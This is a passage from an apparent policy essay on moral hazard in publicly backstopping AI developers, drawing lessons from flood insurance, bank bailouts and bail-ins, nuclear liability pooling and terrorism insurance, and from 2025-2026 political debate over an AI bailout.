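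This difference could make moral hazard weaker for AI than for floods. A levee protects the people who decide whether to build behind it, but defences that protect hospitals from an AI-assisted attack may hardly change what the developer has to lose. In the earlier model, defences that limited the damage from an accident gave a developer no financial reason to become less careful if the accident would still bankrupt it.

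But the same difference makes the surveys of insured households less reassuring. Those households may have continued to protect their homes because insurance couldn't replace everything they could lose, including family photographs and months of normal life. A developer has similar reasons to protect its own offices and staff, but much weaker reasons to protect a hospital it has no connection to. The hospital's patients also can't move away from the danger, as a homeowner who distrusts a levee can, because an AI model that someone else decides to release could harm them wherever they are.

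## Whether a government can credibly refuse to help

A government could try to prevent moral hazard by announcing that it won't help. But helping may still be the best choice after a disaster, and everyone knows this in advance. Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if the government would want to abandon it when the time came to carry it out.

### Houses on a flood plain

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates the problem with a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody built houses there, but if the houses existed, it would be worth building levees to protect them. If people were certain that the government would never build levees, they would live somewhere else. But they can predict that it will protect the houses once they are there, so they build unless a law stops them, and the army's engineers then build the levees.

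Suppose 100 families would each gain $20,000 from living on the flood plain. Without a levee, each would lose $50,000 to floods, so none of them would move there. A levee that prevented all the damage would cost $3 million. Once all 100 houses are built, the government compares that cost with $5 million of flood damage and builds the levee. The families gain $2 million, taxpayers lose $3 million, and society is $1 million worse off than if everyone had stayed away.

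Kydland and Prescott argue that the government in this example can weigh the whole future correctly at every step and still get a bad result. By the time it decides about the levee, the families have already built their homes, so refusing can no longer influence them. The problem disappears only if people ignore what they expect the government to do later, or if their early decisions don't matter to society. How long a company tests a dangerous AI model clearly matters to society, but it is much less clear whether companies pay any attention to future public defences.

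The example is a close match for resilience because it is about levees, not compensation. Suppose a government announces that it won't improve hospital security because it wants AI developers to be careful. If a developer then releases a model that is very good at hacking, better hospital security becomes worth the money, and the government will pay for it. The government's threat to withhold help is also weaker than on the flood plain, because the hospital doesn't belong to the developer.

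The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* applies the same reasoning to disaster relief, where a promise to refuse help is hard to believe without a binding rule. But even a binding rule may not last, because the legislature can repeal it.

Kydland and Prescott mention a law against building, which works, and a charge could work too. If each family had to pay its $30,000 share of the levee before building, families that gained only $20,000 would stay away, while those that gained $40,000 would pay and move in, and society would be better off. Neither policy requires the government to keep a promise to refuse help, because it would still build the levee whenever there were enough houses to protect.

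### Why firms may take the same risks together

A family living alone on the flood plain could not count on a levee, since the government wouldn't spend $3 million to prevent $50,000 of damage. At $50,000 a house, the government would build the levee only if it protected more than 60 houses. A family therefore has reason to move in only if it expects many neighbours.

*Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts* (Farhi and Tirole, 2012) describes a similar pattern among banks. In the paper's model, banks can expand by relying on short-term loans, but they get into trouble if they can't renew those loans in a crisis. The central bank can rescue them by cutting interest rates. This affects the whole economy and does some harm however many banks need help, for example by encouraging bad investments elsewhere. The central bank therefore won't cut rates for a few banks,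 but has little choice if most of them are in trouble. As a result, each bank has reason to take risks when the others do.

Suppose five firms each have a 10 percent chance of failing. Each failure would do $10 billion of damage to the economy, and a rescue would cost $35 billion however many firms it saved, so the government will step in only if at least four fail. If the firms take unrelated risks, a firm that fails has less than a 0.4 percent chance of being rescued, because at least three of the other four would have to fail as well. If all five take the same risk, each still has a 10 percent chance of failing, but they fail together and the government rescues them every time.

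Breaking up large banks does not help in Farhi and Tirole's model, because a hundred small banks that take the same risk create the same problem as a few big ones. They recommend limiting the risk itself, by capping short-term debt or requiring banks to hold assets they can sell quickly.

AI companies' finances fit this model fairly well. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute described companies that invest in and buy from one another in *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, which she gave to the Senate banking committee in June 2026. OpenAI alone had agreed to deals worth more than $1 trillion, including $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. If OpenAI's revenue fell short, it couldn't pay suppliers that have similar deals with each other. A crash would probably hit many of these companies at once, which is when a government finds it hardest to refuse help.

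However, the companies may have ended up with similar risks without planning to. They sell similar products, buy the same chips and depend on the same forecasts of demand, and they would probably do so even if they were sure that no rescue would come. A ban on bailouts also wouldn't stop another kind of help in Farhi and Tirole's model, which is lower interest rates. If an AI crash caused a recession, the central bank would probably cut rates, which would help indebted AI companies along with other borrowers.

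The model applies less well to AI safety. A government would try to contain a serious AI accident even if only one developer had failed, so a developer doesn't need its competitors to fail too in order to get help. Following the same safety practices as its competitors might still protect it from punishment. A regulator can shut down one reckless company fairly easily, but may hesitate to shut down every company that skipped the same test. That protection isn't reliable, though, given that Japan closed nearly all of its reactors after Fukushima.

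### Lehman Brothers and AIG

In September 2008 the American government refused to rescue the investment bank Lehman Brothers, then rescued the insurer AIG a day later. It had already helped JPMorgan Chase buy Bear Stearns that March and taken control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in early September. When Lehman ran out of money, officials looked for a private buyer but would not provide public funds, and the bank filed for bankruptcy on September 15.

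On September 16 the Federal Reserve agreed to lend up to $85 billion to the insurer AIG, which had sold banks protection against losses on mortgage investments. The same day, a money market fund that had lent to Lehman announced that its shares were worth less than a dollar each, and investors began pulling money out of similar funds. The Treasury guaranteed such funds later that week. By early October Congress had approved $700 billion to stabilise the financial system.

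Lehman's bankruptcy shows that a government can refuse to rescue even an enormous firm. Officials later said they had no legal power to save Lehman because it lacked enough good collateral for a loan, although some economists dispute this. If the officials were right, the refusal is weak evidence of their resolve. Either way, the panic that followed made it harder to refuse the next firm. A forecast of what a government would do after a large AI company failed could reasonably give more weight to the rescue of AIG.

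The Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* says the companies rescued in 2008 got extremely favourable terms. The terms were less favourable for AIG's shareholders, since the government took almost 80 percent of the company in return for its loan. But the banks that had bought protection from AIG were paid in full, so they bore none of the loss.

### The uninsured depositors of Silicon Valley Bank

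The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 tested a legal limit on government help. Federal insurance covered each depositor for up to $250,000, and about 94 percent of the money in the bank's accounts was above that amount. Much of it belonged to technology start-ups. Customers withdrew $42 billion on March 9, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

Under the usual rules, depositors would have had to wait to find out how much of their uninsured money they would get back. The government followed those rules for only two days. On Sunday, March 12, it announced that depositors would have access to all their money on Monday, because it feared that customers would start withdrawing from other banks. It used a legal exception for threats to the whole financial system. It did not protect the bank's shareholders or bondholders.

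Many of these depositors were companies with finance departments that could have protected themselves by spreading their money across several banks. The government still wouldn't leave them to bear their losses for a week, so it is hard to imagine the same government refusing to restart a hospital's computers in order to deter AI developers from taking risks.

The deposit insurance fund later recovered the cost through a special charge on banks with large uninsured deposits, so taxpayers didn't pay directly. Silicon Valley Bank, which had caused the problem, didn't pay either, and the charge came too late to make it more careful. But other banks now know that they may have to pay for one another's mistakes.

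### The *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill

The *Deepwater Horizon* drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing eleven workers. Oil poured from the well for almost three months. The Coast Guard directed the response, and the federal government billed BP, which owned most of the well, for its costs. Trout found little government charity in this spill.

The government could start work immediately and still make BP pay, because a 1990 law already required companies to pay for cleaning up their spills. It also knew whose well was leaking, and BP was rich enough to spend more than $60 billion on the clean-up, compensation and penalties.

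Even so, part of the outcome depended on politics. The same law normally limited a company's liability for economic damage from an offshore well, such as fishermen's lost income, to $75 million. BP agreed to pay more after the president and Congress put pressure on it. The accident happened even though BP knew it would have to pay for any clean-up. Certain liability gives a company a reason to be careful, but its managers can still misjudge the danger.

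To copy this arrangement for AI accidents, a government would need a law in place before an accident happened. Otherwise, it would have to rely on existing liability rules or on the developer agreeing to pay.

### What OpenAI's executives said about a backstop

In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said at a *Wall Street Journal* event that a federal guarantee could make it cheaper to borrow for data centers and let the company borrow more relative to its own money. Economists say guarantees encourage risk in almost exactly this way. She withdrew the remark in less than a day, according to Quartz.

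The economist Tyler Cowen asked Sam Altman on a podcast about government insurance for AI like the scheme for nuclear power. Altman thought the government would end up as the "insurer of last resort", but he didn't expect it to write policies as it does for nuclear plants. In a later post saying that OpenAI didn't want guarantees for its data centers, he explained that his comment had been about a catastrophe, such as someone using AI to attack critical infrastructure. He thought only a government could deal with harm on that scale.

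Altman's denial therefore applied to a rescue of OpenAI, but he still expected the government to respond to a catastrophe. This is some of the most direct evidence that a leading developer expects public help after a disaster. It doesn't show that OpenAI tests its models less as a result, and Altman's explanation didn't specify who would pay.

David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, replied to Friar, "There will be no federal bailout for AI." He said the United States had at least five major frontier model developers and that if one failed, others would take its place. According to the Open Markets Institute, he wrote a few weeks later that AI investment accounted for half of economic growth and that "a reversal would risk recession."

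The two statements are compatible. Critics saw the second as a hint that a bailout might come, but it didn't mention one. Sacks's reason for letting one company fail no longer applies if all five fail together, which is when the recession he warned about would be most likely. Farhi and Tirole's model predicts that governments will keep a promise not to bail out a single company but break it when many fail at once.

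Senator Elizabeth Warren suspected that OpenAI was trying to make itself impossible for the government to abandon. She told the White House that the company "may be pursuing a deliberate strategy to entangle itself" with the government and the economy, and noted that it had asked for loan guarantees and tax credits in October 2025. Senator Ron Wyden told Quartz that he wouldn't agree to a rescue unless strong oversight was in place beforehand, which amounts to an explicit guarantee with conditions. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez ruled out a bailout altogether.

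Leicht argues in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* that OpenAI gains more from seeming too big to fail than it would from an actual bailout. The impression reassures investors and discourages politicians from withdrawing their support for the industry. It works best when nobody states it openly, so he thinks Friar's remark harmed OpenAI by provoking officials into denials that would make a later rescue more embarrassing. On this view, a promise not to help has some value even if a government can break it, because breaking it would be politically damaging.

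Leicht also doubts that the government would want to rescue OpenAI. The company employs few people compared with the carmakers that the government saved in 2008 and 2009, and other companies could hire its staff and use its data centers. AI is unpopular with voters, and a crash might weaken the argument that it is strategically vital by suggesting that the technology had fallen short of its promise. But he finds it hard to see how the rest of the industry would survive if OpenAI failed, so the government might rescue the company anyway.

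### The campaign against an AI bailout in 2026

By 2026 opposition to a bailout had become an organised campaign. In August, *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment* (Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) urged Democrats to refuse one. On October 28, Representatives Greg Casar and Maxine Waters presented a House resolution against rescuing AI companies or financial institutions made insolvent by their AI investments. Failing companies would go through bankruptcy instead, according to *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies* (Luckey, 2026). The resolution is nonbinding, so it would make a bailout politically harder but would not prevent one.

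Including financial institutions makes the promise more complete but harder to keep. In 2008 the government rescued financial firms largely because it feared what their failure would do to everyone else. The Open Markets Institute argues that the collapse of technology companies wouldn't spread the way a bank's would. That is a good argument for letting an AI company go bankrupt, but it doesn't apply to a bank that has lent too much to AI companies. Politicians might also panic because, by the institute's own figures, eight American technology companies made up 36 percent of the value of the S&P 500 in March 2026, and about 60 percent of Americans owned shares.

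Senator Adam Schiff wrote on November 19 that Congress must make clear that "No AI company is too big to fail" (Schiff, 2026). He planned to introduce a Senate resolution when Congress returned (Political Wire, *Adam Schiff Plans No-AI-Bailouts Resolution*, 2026). On November 20, the Revolving Door Project, a campaign group, asked Democrats to reject public funds for the industry under any circumstance (*RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout*, 2026). The People United is collecting letters that ask representatives to make the same pledge (*No Bailouts for the AI Billionaires*).

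In the same month, President Trump pressed the board of the chipmaker Nvidia to bring back its chief executive, Jensen Huang. Huang had resigned on November 12 over extramarital affairs, and the company's shares fell. The board brought him back on November 23. *Why Donald Trump believed he needed to get Jensen Huang back* (Madhani and Rugaber, 2026) reports that Trump worried about the falling stock market and feared that a Chinese company might hire Huang.

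*‘Too Big to Fail’?* (Common Dreams, 2026) reported that critics called this the first government bailout of the AI industry. No public money went to Nvidia, so it wasn't a bailout in the usual sense. Trump had other motives, including loyalty to Huang, and he had reported owning at least $12.5 million in Nvidia investments. Still, investors saw a president act within days when one AI company's share price fell. They may give that more weight than a nonbinding resolution.

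The AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* says a bailout has already begun. It cites tax credits for data centers, direct government investment in AI companies and a $1 billion federal loan to restart a nuclear plant that will supply Microsoft. But the institute defines a bailout as support that prevents a collapse, and these companies weren't collapsing. The measures are ordinary subsidies, although investors might take them as a sign of what the government would do in a crisis.

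In a December 1 video, *AI Isn't Too Big to Fail*, Schiff (2026) warned that technology companies could cause a financial crisis if they can't repay their investors. That risk is a strong reason to limit their borrowing now, but a future Congress would also find it hardest to keep his promise during such a crisis.

### Refusing investors but helping victims

Governments can sometimes keep a promise not to cover the losses of companies and their investors. The US government did not rescue Lehman's lenders or Silicon Valley Bank's shareholders. Investors chose to take the risk in the hope of profit. If an AI company goes bankrupt, its data centers can keep running under new owners, so the government can let the investors lose their money without losing the technology.

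A refusal to help the victims of an AI disaster would be far less believable. Patients in a hospital without power didn't take an investment risk, and they can't wait for a court to decide who was responsible. Containing the damage also helps everyone, so a government that stops an epidemic can't avoid protecting the shareholders of the company that caused it.

A government could therefore make Schiff's pledge to let every AI company fail and still spend billions on public defences such as hospital security and emergency teams. Keeping the pledge would make investors more careful, but it wouldn't make developers pay for those defences. The government will provide that help anyway, so its practical choice is whether to charge developers for it.

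A government's promise to charge developers for its help can be time-inconsistent too. Suppose a law requires developers to repay the government for containing an accident, and the bill comes to $20 billion. If paying it would bankrupt a company that the armed forces rely on, the government may decide to reduce the bill or give the company decades to pay. A developer that expects this will take less care than the law intended. BP could afford its bill, so the *Deepwater Horizon* case didn't test whether the government would bankrupt an important company to collect.

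Charging developers before an accident avoids this problem, because the government already has the money when the accident happens. But companies can lobby for lower fees in years when nothing goes wrong. American homeowners lobbied against higher flood insurance premiums, and Congress slowed its planned increases after two years. AI companies are richer and better organised than homeowners, and they would be lobbying before any disaster had shown why the fee was needed.

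## Designs that have limited moral hazard in other industries

Banks, coastal homeowners and nuclear power companies can all expect help that a government would struggle to refuse. Over several decades, governments have tried to keep them careful anyway by making owners and lenders lose money before taxpayers do, charging riskier customers more, withholding support from dangerous places before people moved there, and making a whole industry pay for each member's accidents. Several of these designs have worked fairly well, but each has weaknesses that would matter for AI.

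### Making owners and lenders lose first

A bank's owners can profit from a bet that loses money on average if somebody else bears enough of the losses. Suppose a bet has an even chance of gaining $8 billion or losing $10 billion, so it loses $1 billion on average. If the owners have only $5 billion in the bank, that is the most they can lose, so they gain $1.5 billion on average. If they have $15 billion in the bank, they would bear the whole loss, so they would turn the bet down.

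After the 2008 crisis, the G20 countries agreed on tougher rules for banks whose failure could damage the financial system. The most important banks must have extra capital, which is money from shareholders that the bank never has to repay. They must also issue long-term bonds that regulators can turn into shares if the bank fails (a "bail-in"). Since 2022, the largest global banks have needed capital and bonds that together equal at least 18 percent of their assets, with riskier assets counting for more.

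In a bail-in, the shareholders lose their investment, the bondholders become the new owners, and the bank stays open without taxpayers covering its losses. Bondholders who know this could happen should charge a risky bank more interest, which restores the market discipline that an implicit guarantee removes.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates financial regulators from 24 countries and jurisdictions. The FSB (2021) evaluated the reforms and concluded that banks had become safer and easier to close, and that signs of moral hazard were diminishing. The FSB had helped design the reforms, so it wasn't a neutral judge, but some of its evidence came from market prices.

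The FSB's 2020 draft *Evaluation of the effects of too-big-to-fail reforms* found that bonds exposed to bail-in paid more interest than similar, better-protected bonds. The difference was larger at riskier banks, so lenders had begun to charge for risk. In several countries, credit rating agencies had also stopped assuming that the government would rescue a failing bank's lenders, although they didn't rule it out.

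However, the largest banks could still borrow more cheaply than others. This advantage had shrunk since 2012 but remained at least as large as before the crisis. It was smaller in countries that had carried out more of the reforms. The FSB warned against concluding that the reforms had caused the decline, since governments had introduced other rules at the same time and interest rates were unusually low. Few banks had failed under the reforms, so the FSB had to rely on indirect evidence of how well the reforms would work.

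### The bail-in that Switzerland prepared but didn't use

Credit Suisse, one of Switzerland's two largest banks, became the first big test in March 2023. Customers had withdrawn up to 15 billion Swiss francs a day in October 2022, and withdrawals sped up again after Silicon Valley Bank failed in the United States.

Swiss regulators had spent months preparing a bail-in of Credit Suisse and could have carried it out on Sunday, March 19, according to the FSB's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023). It would have wiped out the shareholders and turned more than 50 billion francs of bonds into shares. The bank would have reopened on Monday with capital equal to about 44 percent of its risk-weighted assets, several times what regulators normally require.

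The government instead arranged for a rival, UBS, to buy the bank. An emergency decree denied shareholders of both banks a vote on the deal. The Swiss central bank offered up to 200 billion francs in new loans, and the government promised to cover up to 9 billion francs of losses after UBS had borne the first 5 billion.

Credit Suisse's shareholders received UBS shares worth 3 billion francs, about 60 percent less than their own shares had been worth on Friday. Owners of the bank's 50 billion francs of bail-in bonds kept them. But the regulator cancelled 16 billion francs of riskier bonds, called AT1s, whose owners got nothing.

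Shareholders normally lose everything before bondholders lose anything, so this partly reversed the usual order. The AT1 contracts did allow the bank to cancel the bonds if it received public support. But in October 2025 a Swiss court revoked the regulator's order (Federal Administrative Court, *Suspension of AT1 cases*, 2025). The regulator, FINMA (2025), said it would appeal. A year later the case was still before the country's highest court, which had just upheld the government's cancellation of bonuses at Credit Suisse (Bilanz, *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni*, 2026). The bonus ruling may matter for future risk-taking, because in Dam and Koetter's German study, moral hazard fell when supervisors acted directly against managers.

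Taxpayers lost nothing, because Credit Suisse repaid its government-guaranteed loans and UBS gave up the loss guarantee in August 2023. The FSB considers its approach sound because the Swiss had a workable bail-in available but preferred the merger.

The regulators had a plan, enough bonds to convert and the support of their foreign counterparts, but they still chose a merger that spared most of the bondholders because they thought it would calm the markets more reliably. People who lend to the next failing bank may reasonably expect to be spared too. A government that required AI developers to bear losses first would be similarly tempted to waive the rule if enforcing it seemed likely to cause a panic.

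### Switzerland's argument over UBS

The Swiss government has since focused on how losses on Credit Suisse's foreign businesses reduced the Swiss parent's capital, which contributed to the bank's trouble saving itself. A Swiss bank can currently finance around half of the value of its foreign subsidiaries with debt, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Too-big-to-fail regulations* (2026).

Suppose a parent bank owns a $50 billion foreign subsidiary, financed with $25 billion of capital and $25 billion of debt. A crisis then cuts the subsidiary's value to $30 billion. The $20 billion loss leaves $5 billion of capital, but the rules would require $15 billion, so the parent must find another $10 billion during the crisis. If it had financed the whole subsidiary with capital, the loss would have left $30 billion, exactly what it would need.

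In April 2026 the government proposed requiring full capital backing. It estimated that UBS's parent bank would have to strengthen its capital by about $20 billion, though the actual shortfall at the start of 2026 would have been about $9 billion. UBS would have seven years to comply.

Parliament has been weakening the proposal slightly. In September, the upper house voted 29 to 16 to require 90 percent backing instead of 100 (trend.at, *UBS-Niederlage in Kapitalstreit in Schweizer Parlament*, 2026). A lower-house committee agreed in November by 13 votes to 12. Bilanz's *Nationalratskommission bestätigt dickeren UBS-Kapitalpuffer* (2026) reports that most of the minority wanted 80 percent, and that the full lower house would debate the bill in December. Voters might make the final decision in a referendum. UBS expects the 90 percent rule to require about $16 billion of extra capital (Colliander,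 *Bakslag för UBS*, 2026).

The government has needed more than three years to get this far, even with a recent disaster as justification. The proposed rule would still make UBS's shareholders bear much more of the bank's foreign losses than they do now. Regulators can also use capital rules to make a company's owners risk more of their own money without knowing the exact chance of a disaster, an advantage that would carry over to AI.

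### Risk-priced premiums for insured deposits

American deposit insurers charged every bank the same rate until 1993. In the 1980s many savings and loan associations, which specialised in home loans, were close to insolvency. Some used insured deposits to make speculative property loans, because their owners would keep any profits and had little left to lose. Resolving the failed associations cost taxpayers about $124 billion.

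Congress responded in 1991 by requiring the FDIC, which insures deposits, to charge riskier banks higher premiums. The FDIC now scores banks on measures such as capital, loan quality and supervisors' ratings. It charges between 2.5 and 42 cents a year for every $100 of assets that a bank has not financed with its own capital. A bank with $100 billion of such assets would pay between $25 million and $420 million a year, depending on its score.

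The economists Armen Hovakimian, Edward Kane and Luc Laeven compared 56 countries in the 1990s and found that explicit deposit insurance encouraged banks to shift risk onto others, but less so where the insurer charged risk-based premiums, limited its cover or made depositors share the losses. This evidence is only suggestive, because countries differ in many other ways.

The American premiums had a serious flaw for about their first decade. Once the insurance fund reached its target in the mid-1990s, the law stopped the FDIC from charging banks with good ratings and plenty of capital. More than 90 percent of banks paid nothing until Congress changed the law in 2006. A bank could take somewhat more risk and still pay nothing, as long as it stayed in the best category. Fees for AI developers could disappear in the same way if a law suspended them once a fund reached its target.

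Insurers can also base premiums on the wrong risk. Silicon Valley Bank had bought long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose, and it depended on large deposits that customers could withdraw in hours. Supervisors still rated it satisfactory until the summer of 2022, less than a year before it failed. Banks have balance sheets, decades of failures to learn from and full-time supervisors, so AI insurers should expect to make worse mistakes.

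The same 1991 law also requires regulators to restrict banks that run short of capital, and usually to close a bank within 90 days if its capital falls below 2 percent of its assets. This limits how long the owners can take risks with insured deposits, even if the FDIC set the bank's premium too low.

### Flood insurance after Risk Rating 2.0

The federal flood insurance program adopted more accurate prices much later than the FDIC did. Under Risk Rating 2.0, which began in October 2021 for new customers and in April 2022 for existing ones, a home's premium depends on features such as its distance from water, the height of its ground floor and the cost of rebuilding it. About 23 percent of existing customers were due an immediate reduction because their old rates, based on flood zones, had been too high.

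Most other customers were due increases, but Congress limits these to 18 percent a year for most homes. Federal auditors calculated in 2023 that the median premium would have to rise from $689 to $1,288 to cover the full risk, which takes four years at that rate. About 9 percent of customers needed an increase of more than 300 percent, which takes at least nine years. The auditors expected that it would take until 2037 for 95 percent of policies to reach the full price, and that the program's premiums would fall $27 billion short in the meantime.

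Raising premiums gradually is kinder to families who bought their homes when insurance was cheap. It would be much harder to justify for AI developers, whose models can become far more dangerous within a year. If a new model made a developer four times as dangerous, a premium with the same limit on increases would take nine years to catch up.

Higher prices also give people a reason to leave the program. It had almost 5 million policies when the new prices began and about 4.7 million three years later. FEMA, which runs it, had projected a loss of about a million policyholders by the end of the decade. Some who left may have bought private cover, but others probably have no flood insurance.

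Suppose floods cause an average of $4,000 of damage to a house each year, and the annual insurance premium rises from $1,000 to $4,000 to match. The owner can elevate the house to reduce the premium or move somewhere safer. Unless a mortgage lender requires flood insurance, the owner can also cancel the policy and hope for a federal grant after the next flood, which is charity hazard. Correct pricing therefore limits moral hazard only if people can't drop the insurance and still expect help. A voluntary premium for AI developers would have the same weakness, since the most dangerous companies would have the strongest reason to refuse to pay.

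It is too early to know how much the new prices have changed where people build. They were still in force at the start of 2026, although Louisiana and nine other states had sued in 2023 to stop them. The program itself is less secure, because Congress has kept it going with short extensions since 2017. It couldn't sell new policies for about six weeks in late 2025, when Congress let it lapse during the government shutdown.

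### Withdrawing support from undeveloped coasts

A government can also refuse help, as long as it does so before many people depend on it. The Coastal Barrier Resources Act of 1982 covers mostly undeveloped land along the Atlantic and Gulf coasts. The law bans federal flood insurance, most federal disaster relief, and federal spending on new roads, bridges and utilities in these areas, according to Resources for the Future's *Comments on the National Strategy for a Sustainable Ocean Economy*. Owners may still build there, but without federal support.

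Druckenmiller, Liao and colleagues (2024) used the law as a natural experiment in *Removing development incentives in risky areas promotes climate adaptation*. An earlier study had compared land inside the boundaries with land just outside in five states, and found more than 75 percent less development inside. Druckenmiller and colleagues avoided this comparison because officials had drawn the boundaries around places that were still empty, so the two sides already differed in 1982. The law might also have pushed development across the boundary, which would exaggerate the difference.

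Druckenmiller and her colleagues therefore used machine learning to imitate how officials had drawn the boundaries and to identify other stretches of coast that the government could have included in 1982 but didn't. They combined these areas into a comparison group that resembled the protected land.

More than 40 years after the law passed, development was 83 percent less dense inside the protected areas than in the comparison areas, and 37 percent denser in neighbouring areas, according to Carrier Management (2024). The law also reduced flood damage and saved the flood insurance program substantial money. Coastal counties gained property tax revenue overall, probably because undeveloped land made neighbouring houses more valuable and better protected from floods.

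The increase next door means the law moved some construction rather than preventing it. Suppose that without the law, a protected area and a neighbouring area of the same size would each have had 100 houses. With the law they have 17 and 137, so the total falls from 200 to 154, or by 23 percent. If the neighbouring area were a little more than twice as large, the total wouldn't fall, but the houses would still be in safer places, which was much of the law's purpose.

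The coastal law provides some of the best evidence that removing public support makes people take less risk. Its effect is much larger than the one Peralta and Scott found for flood insurance, but the two aren't directly comparable. The law withdrew support for roads and disaster relief as well as insurance, and the estimate of its effect covers only the protected land rather than whole counties.

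Other governments can weaken the law by replacing the federal money it withholds, and Resources for the Future's *Fewer Federal Incentives May Help At-Risk Communities Adapt to Climate Change* reports increased subsidies that made up for the loss. The law is also much less useful once a town exists. It can discourage new building in dangerous places, but *Removing development incentives in risky areas promotes climate adaptation* notes that such programs aren't designed to help existing residents move away.

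The refusal has lasted because of its timing. In 1982 the land had few residents who could demand help, so Congress could easily keep its promise, and the promise kept the number of residents low. Congress extended the system in November 2024, adding 294,000 acres for a total of 3.8 million, according to Informed Infrastructure's *Thoughts From Engineers*. But the law, one of the strictest refusals in American disaster policy, still allows emergency action to save lives.

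An AI disaster could harm people anywhere, so a government could not single out an uninhabited area from which to withhold emergency help. It could still withhold support from developers, for example by refusing contracts, loans or tax credits to any company that released a model without adequate testing. Like the coastal law, this would work best if the government started before it depended on the companies involved.

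### Who pays for a nuclear accident

In the 1950s American power companies were reluctant to build nuclear plants because an accident could bankrupt them, and private insurers would cover only a small part of the possible damage. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required the operator of a large plant to buy all the private insurance available, then $60 million. The government promised to cover another $500 million in return for a small fee, and the law capped total liability for an accident at the combined $560 million.

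Congress began to replace this public guarantee in 1975. It required owners of large reactors to pay up to $5 million per reactor towards the damage from a serious accident anywhere in the country. Each new reactor added $5 million to the money available, so the government's share shrank as the industry grew. By November 1982, the owners of 80 reactors could provide $400 million and private insurers $160 million. Together these reached the $560 million cap, so the government's indemnity for large commercial reactors ended.

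Congress later raised the amounts and in 2024 extended the law to 2065. Each plant now carries $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident does more damage than that, the owner of every reactor pays an equal share of the rest, up to about $158 million per reactor. A 5 percent surcharge can raise this to $166 million if that isn't enough. The law limits these payments to about $25 million per reactor per year, so owners can spread them over several years. With about 95 reactors, the insurance and the industry's payments total roughly $16.3 billion.

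| Damage to the public | Paid by the plant's insurer | Paid by all reactor owners | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $300 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| $10 billion | $500 million | $9.5 billion, or $100 million per reactor | Nothing |
| $50 billion | $500 million | $15.8 billion, or $166 million per reactor | $33.7 billion |

If a nuclear accident caused $50 billion in damage, nobody would be legally required to pay the last $33.7 billion. The law caps the nuclear industry's liability and leaves Congress to decide how to compensate the remaining victims. Congress could charge the industry more or use public money. The government has replaced its explicit guarantee against moderate accidents but kept an implicit one against the worst. The industry pays nothing in advance for this implicit guarantee, although CBO estimated in 2008 that the benefit was worth less than 1 percent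 of the cost of nuclear power.

The sharing rule gives the operator little reason to be careful. After a $10 billion accident, a company with one reactor pays $100 million whether the accident happened at its own plant or another company's. If better maintenance cut the chance of an accident at its plant by one percentage point, the company would save only $1 million on average in these payments.

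The operator does have a lot to lose in other ways. In 1979 a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania destroyed a reactor that had been in commercial service for only three months, and the cleanup cost about $1 billion. Insurers paid about $71 million in public compensation and legal costs, so the owners of other reactors paid nothing. No American accident has required their money, so the industry's share of the scheme remains untested.

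### Inspection by other nuclear companies

The Three Mile Island accident in 1979 made nuclear power companies afraid of one another's mistakes. Later that year they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams of experienced engineers to inspect each plant and compare it with the best in the industry. INPO grades each plant and shares the grades with the companies' chief executives but not with the public.

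Nuclear owners insure their own property through a mutual called NEIL, which considers INPO's grades when setting premiums. According to *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, NEIL's members must belong to INPO. The insurer that covers damage to the public also sends engineers to inspect plants and shares its recommendations with the owners.

INPO can also pressure executives. Regulators shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania in 1987 after finding that operators had slept on duty. INPO had warned the plant's owner for years, but the owner did not heed the warnings. INPO took them to the company's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

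The industry became much more reliable after INPO began its inspections. In 1980 a typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year, and by the 1990s it had about one. INPO was only partly responsible, because federal regulators also tightened their rules after Three Mile Island and shutdowns cost the owners money. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* cites research that found INPO very effective, and attributes its success partly to peer pressure and the constant threat of stricter regulation.

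Peer inspection can still miss serious dangers. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a steel lining about a centimetre thick was holding back the pressurised water. The corrosion had developed over several years, and neither INPO, the industry's peer-inspection body, nor federal inspectors had discovered it.

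AI companies would find this kind of cooperation harder. When INPO began, most American power companies were regional monopolies, so they could let another company's engineers learn their methods without losing customers. A rival's engineer who spent two weeks inside an AI laboratory might learn how to build a better model. A specialised insurer or an independent body could employ the inspectors instead, but the companies would have to trust it with their secrets.

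The number of companies also matters. Five AI developers would each have to provide about $3.3 billion to match the $16.3 billion available after a nuclear accident. But each would pay a fifth of the bill for any accident, rather than about one ninety-fifth, so each would have more reason to be careful and to watch the others.

### Terrorism insurance that charges afterwards

The American government also backs insurance against terrorism, but it charges nothing in advance. Many insurers stopped covering terrorist attacks after September 2001, and some builders and property owners couldn't get loans without that coverage. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, commercial insurers must offer terrorism coverage, and the government pays part of the claims after a large attack.

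The government contributes only if total insured losses from certified attacks exceed $200 million in a year. An insurer first pays losses equal to 20 percent of its previous year's premiums in the types of insurance the law covers. The government then pays 80 percent of the rest. The scheme does not cover total annual losses beyond the first $100 billion.

Suppose an insurer that collected $5 billion in premiums receives $6 billion of valid claims after an attack. It pays the first $1 billion and a fifth of the remaining $5 billion, for a total of $2 billion, and the government pays $4 billion. For an attack of this size, the government must later recover 140 percent of what it paid, or $5.6 billion, through a surcharge on commercial insurance policies across the country.

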